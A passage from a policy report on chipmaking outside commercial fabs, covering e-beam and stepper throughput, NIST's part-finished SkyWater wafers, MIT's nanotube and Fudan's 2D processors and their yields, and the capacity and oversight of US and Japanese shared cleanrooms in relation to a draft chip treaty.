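Optical tools print many features at once. A contact aligner exposes a whole six-inch wafer at a time, which has room for nearly 18 billion squares one micrometre across. The *Process Hierarchy* of MEMS Exchange, a US service that arranges fabrication steps for outside customers, lists a stepper with a field 21 mm on a side and a minimum feature of 0.35 micrometres. Each exposure covers 3.6 billion squares of that minimum size.

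An electron beam draws one spot at a time. The resist has to receive a certain electric charge per unit of area, called the dose, before it reacts, so the minimum writing time is

t = (dose × area) / beam current

Suppose the dose is 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the electron beam carries one nanoampere, and the pattern covers a fifth of a six-inch wafer, or about 35 square centimetres. The beam must deliver 3.5 millicoulombs, which takes 3.5 million seconds, or about 41 days, for one layer. Raising the current to 100 nanoamperes would cut this to about ten hours, but electrons repel each other, so a stronger beam makes a wider spot and loses some of the fine detail that was the reason for using the machine.

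| Tool | Finest features | Six-inch wafers per hour, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | About 1 µm | 12, if an operator takes five minutes for each |
| 365 nm stepper | About 0.35 µm | Up to 84 |
| Electron-beam writer | About 10 nm | 0.001, with the one-nanoampere beam above |

The stepper's rate is the maximum for the machines at NIST's NanoFab, which work on wafers of a different size, and the other two rates are estimates. By these figures, the stepper is still more than 80,000 times as fast as the electron beam, and no plausible change to the assumptions would close that gap.

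Wafers per hour is a poor measure for someone who wants only one chip, though. A die 5 mm on a side has 1/700 of the area of a six-inch wafer. With the same dose, current and coverage, the electron beam would write one layer of it in 83 minutes and seven layers in under ten hours. The laboratory also wouldn't have to make or buy masks for each new design. Electron-beam writing may therefore be fast enough for a single small chip, and the furnace, etching and implant steps would take most of the time.

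Laboratories can also combine the tools, using the electron beam for the gates and a stepper for everything else. If the gates cover 1% of the wafer, the 41 days fall to about two. Finer gates make the transistors faster, but the circuit hardly shrinks unless the other layers shrink too. In RIT's 2-micrometre process, the contact holes stay 4 micrometres wide when the gates shrink to 2, and there is an option for 1.5-micrometre gates. A transistor with a much finer gate would still need room for the same holes.

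### Transistors that come ready-made

A laboratory can avoid most of this work if someone else makes the transistors. In a gate array, the maker fills a chip with unconnected transistors, and a designer later adds the wiring to make a particular circuit. Fuller and Kraaijenvanger's *Design and manufacture of a 2K transistor p-well CMOS gate array* describes RIT's teaching gate array, a chip with 2,000 transistors that the student factory produced itself. Students needed about a week for the last four levels of the process.

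NIST offers a more advanced version, but a commercial foundry makes the transistors. NIST had decided against a dedicated CMOS path in its own NanoFab, and in 2022 it began a programme to bring foundry wafers into research laboratories. NIST's *The Nanotechnology Xccelerator* explains that circuit designers could already order small numbers of chips from foundries, but researchers who build new kinds of device had fewer options. They need whole wafers with a flat surface, marks that their own machines can align to, and legal permission to use the designs.

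The eight-inch wafers come from SkyWater, a US foundry. SkyWater makes the transistors with its 130 nm process, which has five metal layers. It stops after the fourth metal layer, polishes the surface flat and leaves the tops of tungsten plugs exposed for researchers to build on. Most of the 30 designs on each wafer test experimental parts such as memory cells, magnetic sensors or biological sensors. One lets a researcher measure thousands of new memory devices, where a university group might otherwise have measured a handful.

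The wafers suit almost any shared cleanroom. They have alignment marks for four makes of stepper, contact aligners and electron-beam writers. A laboratory with smaller tools can have a six-inch or four-inch disc cut from the middle of the wafer, or work on pieces of it.

One of the 30 designs is Carnegie Mellon University's transistor array. NIST's *The Nanotechnology Xccelerator Project Descriptions in brief* lists about 6,000 transistors, along with resistors and capacitors, in 348 identical cells. A student designs a circuit and draws its wiring in a single metal layer with a laser writer, a maskless tool that many university cleanrooms own. Wires in one layer cannot cross, so the chip has built-in links that carry signals underneath. The features in the student's layer are 2 micrometres wide, the same as the smallest transistor in Berkeley's 1994 process. The transistors beneath are made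 in a process fifteen times finer.

NIST says a circuit can be made in as little as 24 hours, though its project descriptions give "less than 1 week". A full university run takes six to eight weeks. Using the array is faster because it leaves out nearly all the steps. Stanford's students need seven masks, four rounds of implantation and several furnace runs, and they can ruin the batch at any of these steps. With the array, they have one coarse layer to get right, and if it fails they can try again on another piece of wafer.

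The 24 hours do not include a great deal of work by other people. NIST announced the programme in September 2022, and SkyWater accepted the masks for production in early 2024. Fourteen lead researchers from ten institutions designed the chips. Google, SkyWater and Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, provided licences, and some of the designs depend on Cadence allowing academics to share silicon with academic partners. A university that runs out of wafers cannot make more. It depends on SkyWater for the transistors and the lower layers of wiring, and on NIST for access to the wafers.

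The array makes chip production harder to supervise because the foundry knows how many wafers it has made but, unlike with ordinary chips, cannot know what circuits people will build on them. An inspector at SkyWater who checked the design against a list of approved circuits would find thousands of unconnected transistors. The laboratory that adds the last layer, or at least its user, knows the circuit, but the laboratory has made no transistors and might not count as a chip producer. At 130 nm, the wafers would also fall outside the MIRI draft's definition of an advanced chip, which starts at 28 nm.

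Each NIST array holds little logic. The 40,000-transistor licence-checking circuit would need at least seven of them, and a circuit with as many transistors as an H100 would need 13 million. Anyone who only wants hardware whose maker does not know its purpose can buy a field-programmable gate array, a mass-produced chip that the buyer configures with software. Ordinary commercial models hold far more logic than NIST's array, and the buyer does not need a cleanroom.

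## Research processors made from carbon nanotubes and molybdenum disulfide

Berkeley, Stanford and RIT made their circuits in silicon, using methods industry had already developed. Some university teams instead make transistors from new materials, and two have built complete processors. In 2019, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published RV16X-NANO, which has 14,702 carbon nanotube transistors. Fudan University in Shanghai followed in 2025 with RV32-WUJI, which has about 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors. Both processors use RISC-V, a free set of basic instructions that commercial chips also use.

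### MIT's nanotube processor

A carbon nanotube is a cylinder of carbon atoms one or two nanometres wide. In a nanotube transistor, a row of these tubes replaces silicon in the channel, the part that carries current when the transistor is on. Researchers hope such circuits will use about a tenth as much energy as silicon circuits.

*Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau et al., 2019) describes a process of more than 100 steps on six-inch wafers. It starts with two layers of metal wiring, and the second layer also forms the transistors' gates. The wafer then sits in a solution of nanotubes, which stick to the surface at a density of 40 to 60 per micrometre. Oxygen plasma removes the tubes outside the transistors. Platinum contacts and a coating of silicon oxide make a transistor p-type, while titanium contacts and a coating of hafnium oxide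 make it n-type. Once the starting wafer has its insulating oxide, no step heats it above about 325 °C. Some steps in making silicon CMOS need more than 1,000 °C, which would ruin any wiring already underneath.

Nanotubes clump into bundles that contaminate the wafer, a problem silicon does not have. To remove the bundles, the team coats the wafer with a polymer and then shakes it in solvent with ultrasound, which leaves the single tubes in place. This cuts the number of bundles more than 250-fold.

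The other problem is that about one tube in 10,000 behaves as a metal, so the transistor cannot switch it off. The team calculated that in a circuit of a million gates, only about one tube in 100 million could be metallic, a purity no supplier can provide. RV16X-NANO has more than 10 million tubes, so it probably has about 1,000 metallic ones. Some pairs of gates still work when a tube is metallic and others do not, so the team limited its design software to 23 of the 63 building blocks in its library, chosen to exclude every pair that would fail.

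Christian Lau, then a graduate student at MIT, did nearly all the manufacturing, making every RV16X-NANO wafer and packaging the chips. Analog Devices, a US chipmaker, helped fund the project, and three of its engineers were co-authors, one of whom worked on the processor's architecture. The design software came from the industry's usual suppliers, and the nanotube solution was similar to a commercially available one. Tom's Hardware's *MIT Engineers Build 15,000-Transistor Carbon Nanotube RISC-V Chip* also names SkyWater, the foundry for NIST's part-finished wafers, as a later partner.

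The processor's first program printed "Hello, world! I am RV16XNano, made from CNTs." The team also successfully ran all 31 instructions in the processor's instruction set. The processor works on 16 bits at a time and keeps its programs and data in a separate memory chip. It ran at 10 kHz, or 10,000 clock cycles a second, because the test equipment could go no faster. In a simulation based on measured transistors, its maximum speed was 1.19 MHz.

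Each wafer held 32 processors. Hills and colleagues do not give the number that worked.

### Fudan's processor on sapphire

Molybdenum disulfide forms sheets three atoms thick, and engineers call such materials two-dimensional (2D). A transistor's gate controls a thin channel better than a thick one, so a 2D transistor should leak less current than a silicon one at very small sizes.

In May 2025, Semiconductor Today described how Fudan and its partner, Shaoxin Laboratory, made WUJI. The molybdenum disulfide sheet grows on a four-inch sapphire wafer in a furnace, where molybdenum oxide at 700 °C and sulfur at 220 °C react for 15 minutes. A company, Shenzhen Six Carbon Technology, supplied most of the coated wafers. The team then built the transistors and four layers of connections on top. Ion implantation does not work on a sheet three atoms thick, so the team set each transistor's switching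 voltage by making its gate from either aluminium or gold. All the transistors are n-type, as are those made in Berkeley's student course.

The channels are 3 micrometres long, which a contact aligner can easily pattern. The hard part was getting thousands of transistors to behave alike. The team used machine learning to find out how each step affected the finished devices. The whole effort took five years, according to the Chinese trade site Laoyaoba.

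WUJI's published test was two additions, with the results 1971, the year of Intel's first microprocessor, and 2025, the year of WUJI's publication. The processor ran at 1 kHz and used 0.43 milliwatts. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor on two-dimensional semiconductor platform* (Zhang and Li, 2025) gives its top speed as a few kilohertz. The paper shows 24 processors on one wafer, each on a die 6 mm square, but does not report how many worked.

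Some of the publicity makes WUJI sound more powerful than it is. Fudan University's *Chinese scientists develop atoms-thin chips to boost computational power* (2025) says it can add and subtract "up to 4.2 billion data points". That figure is really the largest number any 32-bit processor can handle (2³² is about 4.29 billion). WUJI is also slower than its clock speed suggests. *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026), a review of 2D chips, explains that it handles one bit per clock cycle, so a 32-bit operation takes 32 cycles. At 1 kHz that is about 31 additions a second.

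### Comparison with commercial chips

| Chip | Year | Transistors | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 740 kHz |
| Intel 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | 5 MHz |
| RV16X-NANO | 2019 | 14,702 | 10 kHz (1.19 MHz simulated) |
| RV32-WUJI | 2025 | About 5,900 | 1 kHz |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | About 1.8 GHz |

Both research processors have more transistors than Intel's 1971 chip and fewer than its 1978 chip. Both ran far slower than the 1971 chip in their makers' published tests. The H100 has about 5 million times as many transistors as RV16X-NANO, and newer accelerators have even more.

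The gap in useful work is much larger. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second when training an AI model. WUJI does 31 additions a second, so it would need about a million years to do as many operations as the H100 does in one second. This comparison understates the gap, because the H100's operations include multiplications.

The research chips also have far fewer transistors per unit area than commercial chips. RV16X-NANO's core is 6.9 mm on a side and holds about 300 transistors per square millimetre, compared with roughly 100 million at the 7 nm node. At RV16X-NANO's density, a circuit with as many transistors as an H100 would cover a tennis court. Logic filled only 40% of the core, but tighter packing could have shrunk the circuit by a factor of 2.5 at most.

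A simple controller is a fairer target for these processes. The licence-checking circuit described earlier has about 40,000 transistors, nearly three times as many as RV16X-NANO and seven times as many as WUJI. Whether either process could make a circuit that large depends mostly on yield.

### From one gate to a whole processor

The "manufacturing yield of 99.77%" that Zhang and Li credit to WUJI is for inverters, not whole processors. Inverters are the simplest logic gates, and they turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The team built a test array of 900 inverters, and 898 worked.

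A processor needs all its gates to work. If each gate works with probability *p*, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance that all *n* gates work is

pⁿ

| Gates in the circuit | Chance that all work if p = 0.9977 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

With only two failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.8%, so the chance that 1,000 gates all work could be anywhere from 76% to 0.03%.

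Fudan's results provide a check on the formula. Semiconductor Today reports that 99.92% of single transistors worked. If failures were independent, about 40% of registers (small stores for numbers) with 1,152 transistors would work, but the measured yield was 7%. The team attributes the fall in yield partly to unstable tools and a lower-grade cleanroom than industry uses.

The register probably failed more often than predicted because it contains parts that a test of single transistors misses, such as long wires and connections between layers. Its gates also have to drive one another, so a transistor that passes a test by itself may be too weak in the circuit. The assumption that faults are independent doesn't explain the gap, because clustered faults raise the yield.

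The independence assumption fails for the whole processor. Extending the register's 7% yield to 5,900 transistors implies that only about one WUJI in 820,000 should work. At 24 per wafer, the team would have needed about 34,000 wafers to get one. It clearly did not make that many, so some dies must have had far fewer faults than average, or the rest of the processor must be easier to make than the register. The working chip may also have had faults that the two sums did not reveal. MIT's test of every instruction is stronger evidence of a sound processor, though it did not try every combination of inputs.

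In 2017, a team at the Vienna University of Technology built a one-bit processor from 115 molybdenum disulfide transistors. According to Trakarnvanich and colleagues, its modules had yields of nearly 80%, but the complete processor's yield was only a few per cent. By comparison, four independent modules with 80% yields would all work 41% of the time. The main cause of the low yield was damage to the film when the team moved it from one surface to another, which is one reason to build directly on the disc where the film grew.

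The nanotube results look better. Hills and colleagues tested 10,400 gates on a single die and all worked, so the true failure rate is probably below one in 3,500. Even at that rate, a circuit with RV16X-NANO's 3,762 logic stages would have no faults about a third of the time, or on about ten dies per wafer. But the team counted a gate as working if its output covered more than 70% of the ideal voltage range, and some gates with metallic tubes only just passed. The test gates were also identical and separate, like Fudan's inverters, so the estimate may be too optimistic for the same reasons.

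At its reported yield, Fudan's process has almost no chance of producing a working copy of the 40,000-transistor controller, because 0.08% of the transistors would fail, or about 32 per copy. Ordinary silicon from a university line would be a much better choice.

### What came after the two processors

In 2019, MIT News' *MIT engineers build advanced microprocessor out of carbon nanotubes* reported that the team had begun introducing its nanotube methods at a commercial silicon foundry, with support from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Max Shulaker, who led the project, said that chips made entirely from nanotubes might be on sale in less than five years.

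A later review, *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), says that a team led by Bishop, one of the RV16X-NANO co-authors, made nanotube transistors using a foundry's standard eight-inch tools with few changes. The review presents this as the link between MIT's university-scale process and one suitable for manufacturing. Lau (2022), in *A Manufacturing Methodology for Carbon Nanotube-based Digital Systems*, tested how nanotube transistors age in a commercial facility and concluded that they could be about as reliable as silicon ones. But instability was still a problem five years after Shulaker's forecast. *Overcoming Ambient Drift and Negative-Bias Temperature Instability in Foundry Carbon Nanotube Transistors* (2024), whose corresponding author had also worked on RV16X-NANO, is about transistors whose behaviour changes with exposure to air and with use.

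Fudan's work led to a company, Shanghai AtomIC Technology (Yuanjiwei in Chinese). Bao Wenzhong, one of the WUJI project's leaders, founded it in February 2025, about two months before the WUJI paper appeared. China Daily's *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip* (January 2026) reported that the company's demonstration line would begin "full-scale production" by June. Bao planned to match silicon's 90 nm node in 2026, 28 nm in 2027, and 5 nm or even 3 nm in 2028.

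The line the company unveiled on 9 July is more modest than that report suggested. *China launches first 8-inch 2D chip line to bypass EUV limits* (Li, 2026) describes a pilot line for engineering tests and small batches. It uses eight-inch wafers and, according to *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (Jiang, 2026), covers every stage from making the 2D material to the finished chip. *China's Yuanjiwei Eyes 5nm-Equivalent Chips Without EUV by 2029* (TrendForce, 2026) reports that the company has begun to make chips to customers' designs, and that its first design kit, version 0.1, is for a 500 nm process. The company still hopes to match 90 nm by the end of 2026 and now expects to match 5 nm in 2029.

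Research on 2D circuits has also continued elsewhere, but the circuits have not become much more complex. In May 2026, Trakarnvanich and colleagues still ranked WUJI among the most complex 2D processors. They describe a newer computer that uses true CMOS but is smaller than WUJI, with about 2,000 transistors. They also describe a slightly larger circuit, a memory with 6,144 transistors. The memory repeats one six-transistor cell 1,024 times, so it is easier to design than a processor, and the other cells can still work if one is bad. Another team needed about 130 batches of experiments to produce a one-bit processor with 120 transistors.

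Large companies have not solved the yield problem either. James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling*, reports that imec, ASML and TSMC made n-type and p-type 2D transistors on a twelve-inch wafer with standard production tools. The gates were 28 nm long, about a hundredth the length of WUJI's channels, and 94% of the devices worked. That yield is high for single transistors, but if failures were independent, only about 0.2% of circuits with 100 such transistors would work.

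### Possibility and production capacity

RV16X-NANO and WUJI show that a university team can make a working processor from a new material. They are weak evidence of production capacity, because one working chip is enough to set a record. The published accounts of the two chips omit both the yield of whole processors and the number of wafers the laboratories could process, and the reports on AtomIC's line omit its output.

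The line itself is better evidence that 2D chips are moving towards production, because a company that takes customers' designs has to make the same process work repeatedly. According to TechNews' *中新創啟用首條 2D 半導體試產線！拚三年內擺脫 EUV、實現 5 奈米等效晶片* (2026), the company finished building the line in January and spent about half a year adjusting the equipment and process. But a 500 nm design kit is far from a 5 nm chip. Trakarnvanich and colleagues say no one has yet shown 2D transistors with gates under 10 nm that match silicon on even three of five basic measures. The best results at that size come from single devices, with no large sample to show they are repeatable.

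If the company reached its 2029 target, treaties that rely on control of EUV machines would lose one of their main bottlenecks. The MIRI draft's 28 nm limit would also need a clearer definition, because a chipmaker could argue that a 2D process "equivalent" to 28 nm is not a 28 nm process, especially if its transistors are larger than the label suggests.

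## The US open-access network: 71 facilities and 15,000 users a year

Fudan's team worked on WUJI for five years, but most users of shared cleanrooms need far less time. In the United States, the best figures on these users come from the National Nanotechnology Coordinated Infrastructure (NNCI), a network of university laboratories and their partners. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, supported the network with about $165 million from 2015 to 2025 and chose its 16 sites from more than 50 proposals. According to NNCI (2026), the annual report of the network's coordinating office, each site agreed to admit outsiders "with as minimal a burden as possible".

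### Who the users are

From October 2024 to September 2025, the network's last full year, 15,263 people used its 71 facilities for a total of about 1.2 million hours. The facilities have more than 2,200 tools.

| Where the users came from | Users | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| The sites' own institutions | 11,341 | 77.4% |
| Companies | 2,128 | 12.6% |
| Other US universities, colleges and schools | 1,442 | 6.9% |
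| Government | 308 | 2.9% |
| Foreign institutions | 44 | 0.2% |

The average user spent 79 hours a year in the facilities, or about two working weeks. Electronics researchers averaged 127 hours. Total use comes to about two people per facility at any moment, averaged over every hour of the year, but this includes some hours when tools ran unattended.

Many of the 71 facilities could not make a chip. They include a centre in Montana that studies biofilms (layers of bacteria) and a nuclear reactor programme in North Carolina. Electronics took up only 17% of the hours, and geology and earth sciences 7.5%, mostly for examining samples.

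NNCI classifies users by their home institution, so its figure of 44 foreign users leaves out, for example, a German doctoral student at Stanford. The figure is therefore almost no guide to how many users are foreign citizens, which is what matters in US export law.

The external users came from 616 small companies (fewer than 500 employees) and 210 large ones, and from universities and public bodies. Another 139 companies are missing from the published list because their contracts with a site require anonymity. The site that signed the contract knows who its customer is, but the coordinating office can't tell whether some of the 139 also appear on the list under their own names. About one company in seven is therefore anonymous at the network level. Around 50 companies, agencies and other organisations used more than one site, and the office can't tell whether they sent the same people to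 each site or worked on the same project.

External users accounted for 23% of the hours but paid $23.6 million of the $56.6 million in fees. They paid about $87 an hour, compared with $35 for internal users.

### How a user gets in

Each NNCI site sets its own admission rules, but the steps are usually similar. A newcomer describes the project, including the tools and materials it needs. Staff check that their equipment can do the job and that the materials won't contaminate it. For an external user, the employer or university then signs a contract covering fees, liability and the ownership of inventions. The newcomer then receives safety training, lessons on each tool, and access to the booking system.

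ASRC Nanofabrication Facility's *Policies Regarding Loss of Access and After-Hours Access* describes the later steps at a cleanroom of the City University of New York, which is not an NNCI site. Members must complete onboarding, safety training and an orientation before entering. Staff then certify them on each tool they want to use unsupervised.

The New York cleanroom is open day and night. Outside office hours, about three-quarters of the week, members can work without staff supervision if they hold the facility's safety certificate and have shown that they are competent and responsible. An iris scanner controls the door. Members may not switch on a tool for someone else or use one that another member has switched on. This rule protects expensive machines from untrained people and keeps the usage log accurate about who did the work.

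The policy lists 30 violations, from wearing the wrong gloves to bringing in an unauthorised guest. They concern safety, cleanliness and conduct, and none is about what a member makes. Staff may still ask about projects, since a disciplinary code wouldn't normally cover project review, but the list suggests what they look out for from day to day.

Some external users, whom the NNCI calls remote users, never enter the building and pay staff to process or examine their samples.

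### What staff learn about a project

Staff learn a good deal about users' work by keeping the laboratory running. An experienced engineer could often use a list of approved materials and a usage log like the NanoFab's to work out what type of device someone is making. A user who grows a thin, clean oxide, deposits polysilicon and sends wafers out for boron and arsenic implants is almost certainly making silicon transistors.

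The purpose of the circuit is much harder to see. It depends on the pattern on the masks, since the same CMOS recipe can make a motor controller or an amplifier for a laboratory instrument. Staff who help with lithography or process wafers for remote users may see the pattern, but it takes a specialist to work out what a layout of several thousand transistors does, and cleanroom safety and billing don't require it. A customer with a proprietary project also has a commercial reason not to explain. US export law adds questions about citizenship and licences for some work.

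The coordinating office knows much less than the sites do. It collects each site's totals for users, hours, fees and training, broken down by type of institution and field of research. Users often choose the field themselves, and may name their department rather than describe their work.

### An estimate of what the network could make

The NNCI's common statistics don't include wafer counts, so any figure for output has to be an estimate. The estimate below is the number of lots the network could finish in a year if everyone stopped their own research and made ordinary silicon CMOS. It is meant as an upper limit, and real output is certainly much lower.

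The estimate assumes that each lot takes 240 hours of work. Stanford, an NNCI site, allowed six weeks for its CMOS course, which is 240 hours at 40 hours a week. The figure is also 240 hours per lot for RIT's student factory, on the plausible assumption that its 20 or so students each worked 12 hours a week all year to make their 50 lots. The estimate also assumes ten wafers per lot, because RIT's lots had about that many.

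| Step | Assumption | Lots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Use all 1.2 million hours | 240 hours per lot | 5,000 |
| Remove microscope work and other research that makes no devices | 42% of hours remain | 2,100 |
| Remove sites without a full set of matching tools | Half of those remain | 1,100 |
| Remove tools too contaminated for silicon transistors | A quarter of those remain | 270 |

The 42% combines the shares of electronics, optics, physics, tiny mechanical devices and process development. Leaving out materials research, which includes some device-making, lowers the figure, while counting all the time that electronics researchers spend at microscopes raises it.

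The other two shares are guesses. Every tool on a CMOS lot's route must accept the same size of wafer, and one missing tool is enough to stop the lot. Furnaces and etchers that have handled gold or copper are also usually off limits to CMOS wafers, because traces of those metals can spoil silicon transistors. A laboratory could clean or replace some of its tools, but that would take time and money.

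The result is 270 lots, or 2,700 wafers a year. TSMC can start that many in less than an hour and a half.

This comparison doesn't depend much on the guesses. Without any of the reductions, the network would make 50,000 wafers, or about a day of TSMC's capacity. If practised crews also needed only 60 hours per lot and put 25 wafers in each, the total would be 500,000 wafers, or 11 days of TSMC's capacity. TSMC's wafers also have nine times the area of the four-inch wafers in Stanford's course.

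The network's output is negligible for AI accelerators. In a 2-micrometre process like Stanford's, a circuit with as many transistors as one H100 would cover more than 6,000 four-inch wafers, over twice the whole network's estimated annual output of 2,700 wafers. A 350 nm process on six-inch wafers would need about 90 wafers per H100, so 2,700 wafers would hold as many transistors as 30 H100s. However, those transistors would be spread over so many separate dies that they could not do the work of even one H100.

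For a simple controller such as the licence-checking circuit, however, a four-inch wafer would give about 40 working copies at 2 micrometres and one fatal defect per square centimetre. A lot would therefore yield about 400 chips, and 270 lots more than 100,000.

One lot would take 240 hours, about as much as three average users spend in a year and 0.02% of the network's total. Only the staff of the laboratory where it happened might notice, because the lot would not stand out in the annual statistics. At the average external fee, those hours would cost about $21,000, or roughly $50 per working chip, excluding masks, wafers and outside implants. Factory-made controllers often cost a few dollars or less, so a buyer would need an unusual reason to choose the cleanroom.

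### The successor programme

NSF's funding for the NNCI officially ended in August 2025, but 13 of the 16 sites have carried on under no-cost extensions, which give them more time to spend money they already have. NSF plans a replacement that adds equipment for quantum research. The call for proposals, *National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure (NQNI)*, offers $60 million to $100 million over five years for 8 to 16 sites, each of which would receive $500,000 to $2 million a year.

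Applications closed on 14 May 2026. The government's grants listing, NSF's *National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure (NQNI)* (2026), still listed 16 expected awards after an update on 5 October. NSF does not appear to have named the winners by early December.

The money is mainly for staff who recruit and train external users. Sites can't spend it on buildings, or on buying or repairing tools, so the programme will not directly increase what the laboratories can make, though it could change who uses them. Sites must charge academics from elsewhere the same fees as their own researchers, and should look for ways to make access easier for companies, especially small ones. NSF presents the programme as a way for students, faculty and small businesses to turn ideas into technology.

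Sites must also open their tools to "any research project of merit" and accept the risks of unusual processes and materials. The call lists AI hardware among its suggested research directions. Applicants must explain how outside users will apply and how the site will decide which projects to accept, but NSF sets no common test for those decisions.

The call adds no security terms to NSF's standard award conditions, though general laws such as export controls still apply. NSF could have used the awards to require every site to keep the same records or ask users the same questions about their projects. But even the largest award is smaller than the $3.5 million a year that the average NNCI site earned in fees, so a site that found the conditions too burdensome might have gone without the grant.

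Openness also has some advantages for oversight. Every site should publish its tools, fees and access procedure on a website that requires no login, so an inspector would at least know which machines the site had.

### Shared recipes in California and abroad

Moving a process from one university cleanroom to another is hard because the tools, wafer sizes and local habits differ. MOSIS 2.0, a project in southern California, is trying to make it easier. Its *Nanofab Prototyping* describes a service at the University of Southern California (USC) that gives customers access to seven university cleanrooms: those of USC, Caltech, and the University of California at Irvine, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego and Santa Barbara. Three factories that serve the US military, belonging to Northrop Grumman, Teledyne and HRL Laboratories, are also partners.

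The service has an online catalogue of process flows, which are step-by-step recipes shown next to drawings of the device. A customer can start from one of these or draw up a new one and send it to the service's engineers for comment. The engineers can then develop the process, oversee fabrication and arrange tests at each critical step. This partly standardises the seven cleanrooms, although each keeps its own tools and specifications.

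If lots could move freely between laboratories, a missing tool at one site would no longer stop them. Removing the reduction for mismatched tools from the estimate above would double the output to about 530 lots. But contamination could become a bigger problem, because each laboratory would have to trust that the wafers had not picked up a forbidden metal at another site.

MOSIS 2.0 says its partners have extensive experience with silicon CMOS and can work on wafers of up to 300 mm, but the maximum sizes it lists for individual processes are 200 mm. Its examples are high-frequency transistors in gallium nitride and other compounds, light guides, pressure sensors and neural probes. None is a digital logic chip. For now, the service looks more like a way to develop specialised devices than a way to manufacture chips across multiple sites.

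Engineers who review a customer's recipe and supervise the work also learn more about the project than staff who only train people and maintain machines. Their records would be more useful to an inspector than a list of tool hours, because the records would show the intended sequence of steps. The inspector would still need the mask layout to find out what the circuit did.

A looser form of cooperation is developing between countries. In December 2024 David Gottfried, who directs the NNCI's coordinating office, discussed cooperation with the head of the Australian laboratory network and a representative of the European one. In 2025 these three networks and their Canadian and Japanese counterparts formed a consortium called Global Nanolab. According to NNCI, the consortium has collected the members' online training materials on one website and connected their specialists in etching, lithography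 and deposition.

Global Nanolab's stated aims include sharing "standardised processes", which should help good recipes spread faster, including between countries with different export rules. At its founding workshop in Bologna, delegates discussed staff exchanges, working groups, training, programmes for poorer countries and a joint conference. They did not discuss common rules for admitting users or keeping records, but the consortium would be an obvious place to agree on them, since it already brings together people who run such laboratories.

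### The proposed census

The United States has no complete public list of its shared cleanrooms. In the *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)*, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommend a census of the instruments, staff and facilities open to outside researchers at the university, regional and national levels. The results would appear on a public map, and the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, a federal body, would update the census every year.

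The review aims to help more people find and use the tools, not to monitor chips. It compares the laboratories to the interstate highways, which the government built for everyone. But anyone who wanted to monitor chipmaking equipment outside commercial factories would need much the same list. The MIRI draft treaty, for example, leaves its full list of controlled equipment to a later annex, and negotiators would need to know what equipment universities own to judge how many of them a given wording would affect.

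The National Academies also recommend a standard database of facilities and their users, which would eventually collect its data automatically. They had found it hard to get an overall picture because facilities keep different kinds of data. The NNCI has the same problem on a smaller scale. It gives its sites a common definition of facility hours, under which a person using several tools in a cleanroom counts only once, but it doesn't standardise the data they send. Its report gives two totals for the year that differ by exactly 1,000 hours, probably because of a typing error.

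Neither recommendation mentions wafers. An inspector could use a census to locate the steppers and the database to see how many people use each site. The inspector would also need to know how many wafers a laboratory processes, and how far through the process each one gets, to estimate how many chips it makes. Laboratories could add a wafer count to their logs fairly easily, although many users don't process whole wafers.

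It is also unclear who would carry out the census. Gottfried met the leaders of the federal coordination office every month until that office was reorganised in mid-2025. NSF's new programme may produce a partial substitute, because one of its sites will receive about $700,000 a year to coordinate the others and build a web portal describing their tools. But the portal would cover at most 16 sites and their partners, and the previous network did not include the cleanrooms at Berkeley, MIT or NIST.

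## Tohoku University's open fabrication facility, where companies may make products for sale

In the US network, about one user in seven comes from a company. At Tohoku University's shared cleanroom in Sendai, Japan, company users outnumbered the university's own by 2014. Since 2013, the university has also let companies make products there for sale.

### A transistor factory reopened

According to *Accelerating MEMS Development by Open Collaboration at Hands-On-Access Fab, Tohoku University* (Totsu, Moriyama and colleagues, 2018), the cleanroom used to be a factory where the electronics company Tokin, and later its successor, made power transistors on four-inch wafers. A power transistor is a single large switch for heavy currents, so the line had never made logic chips. Production stopped in 2008, and the university took over the building and machines.

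Staff restarted the old equipment, adapted much of it for six-inch wafers and opened the line to outside engineers in 2010. By 2017 the facility had more than 120 pieces of equipment, including over 20 used machines donated by companies. It uses about 1,200 of the cleanroom's 1,800 square metres.

The facility's Japanese name means "prototyping coin laundry". Tohoku University's *Hands-on-access fab* describes how companies without their own cleanroom send employees to run the machines and pay by the hour. In 2017, a week's use cost a company ¥100,000 to ¥200,000 on average, or roughly $900 to $1,800. Two of the nine support staff had worked for the company that made power transistors on the same line. More than 330 companies have used the facility, including makers of materials, machinery and devices.

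Most users come to the facility to develop MEMS (microelectromechanical systems), devices with tiny moving parts, such as the motion sensors in phones. Each MEMS device tends to need its own materials and sequence of steps. Totsu and colleagues say this is why the work is hard to standardise and why a company new to it needs experienced help as much as machines.

A new user first discusses the plan with staff. According to Tohoku University's *How to utilize*, the user then applies online and gets access once a review committee approves the proposal. The facility's current guide, Tohoku University's *試作コインランドリ利用者向け 西澤センターご利用案内* (2026), also requires about an hour of safety training, an entry card and a new application for each project every year. After each session, users record what they used.

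Users may keep their research confidential, and the guide instructs them to log it on a separate computer. But Totsu, Moriyama and colleagues (2014), in *東北大学試作コインランドリ*, explain that the facility normally passes on any recipe a user develops with the university's help. They tell newcomers that sharing results reduces failed runs, which frees machines and staff. They do not explain how this works for a confidential project.

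### The conditions for making products

Tohoku allows production because it wants to see its research tested in the market and to learn from whatever goes wrong. A company that wants to make a product fills in a separate application form and a worksheet showing how much of the facility it would occupy. The main conditions are:

- The company must have developed the device with the university's technical support, and must still be improving it.
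- The company may occupy no more than 5% of the facility's capacity.
- It must report its results and problems to the university every six months, and send a final report within six months of stopping.
- It may make the same product for at most three years.
- The university accepts no liability.

The 2014 article gives the formula for the 5% limit. For each machine, the company multiplies the floor area by the hours of use in a year. It adds these up and divides by the facility's total:

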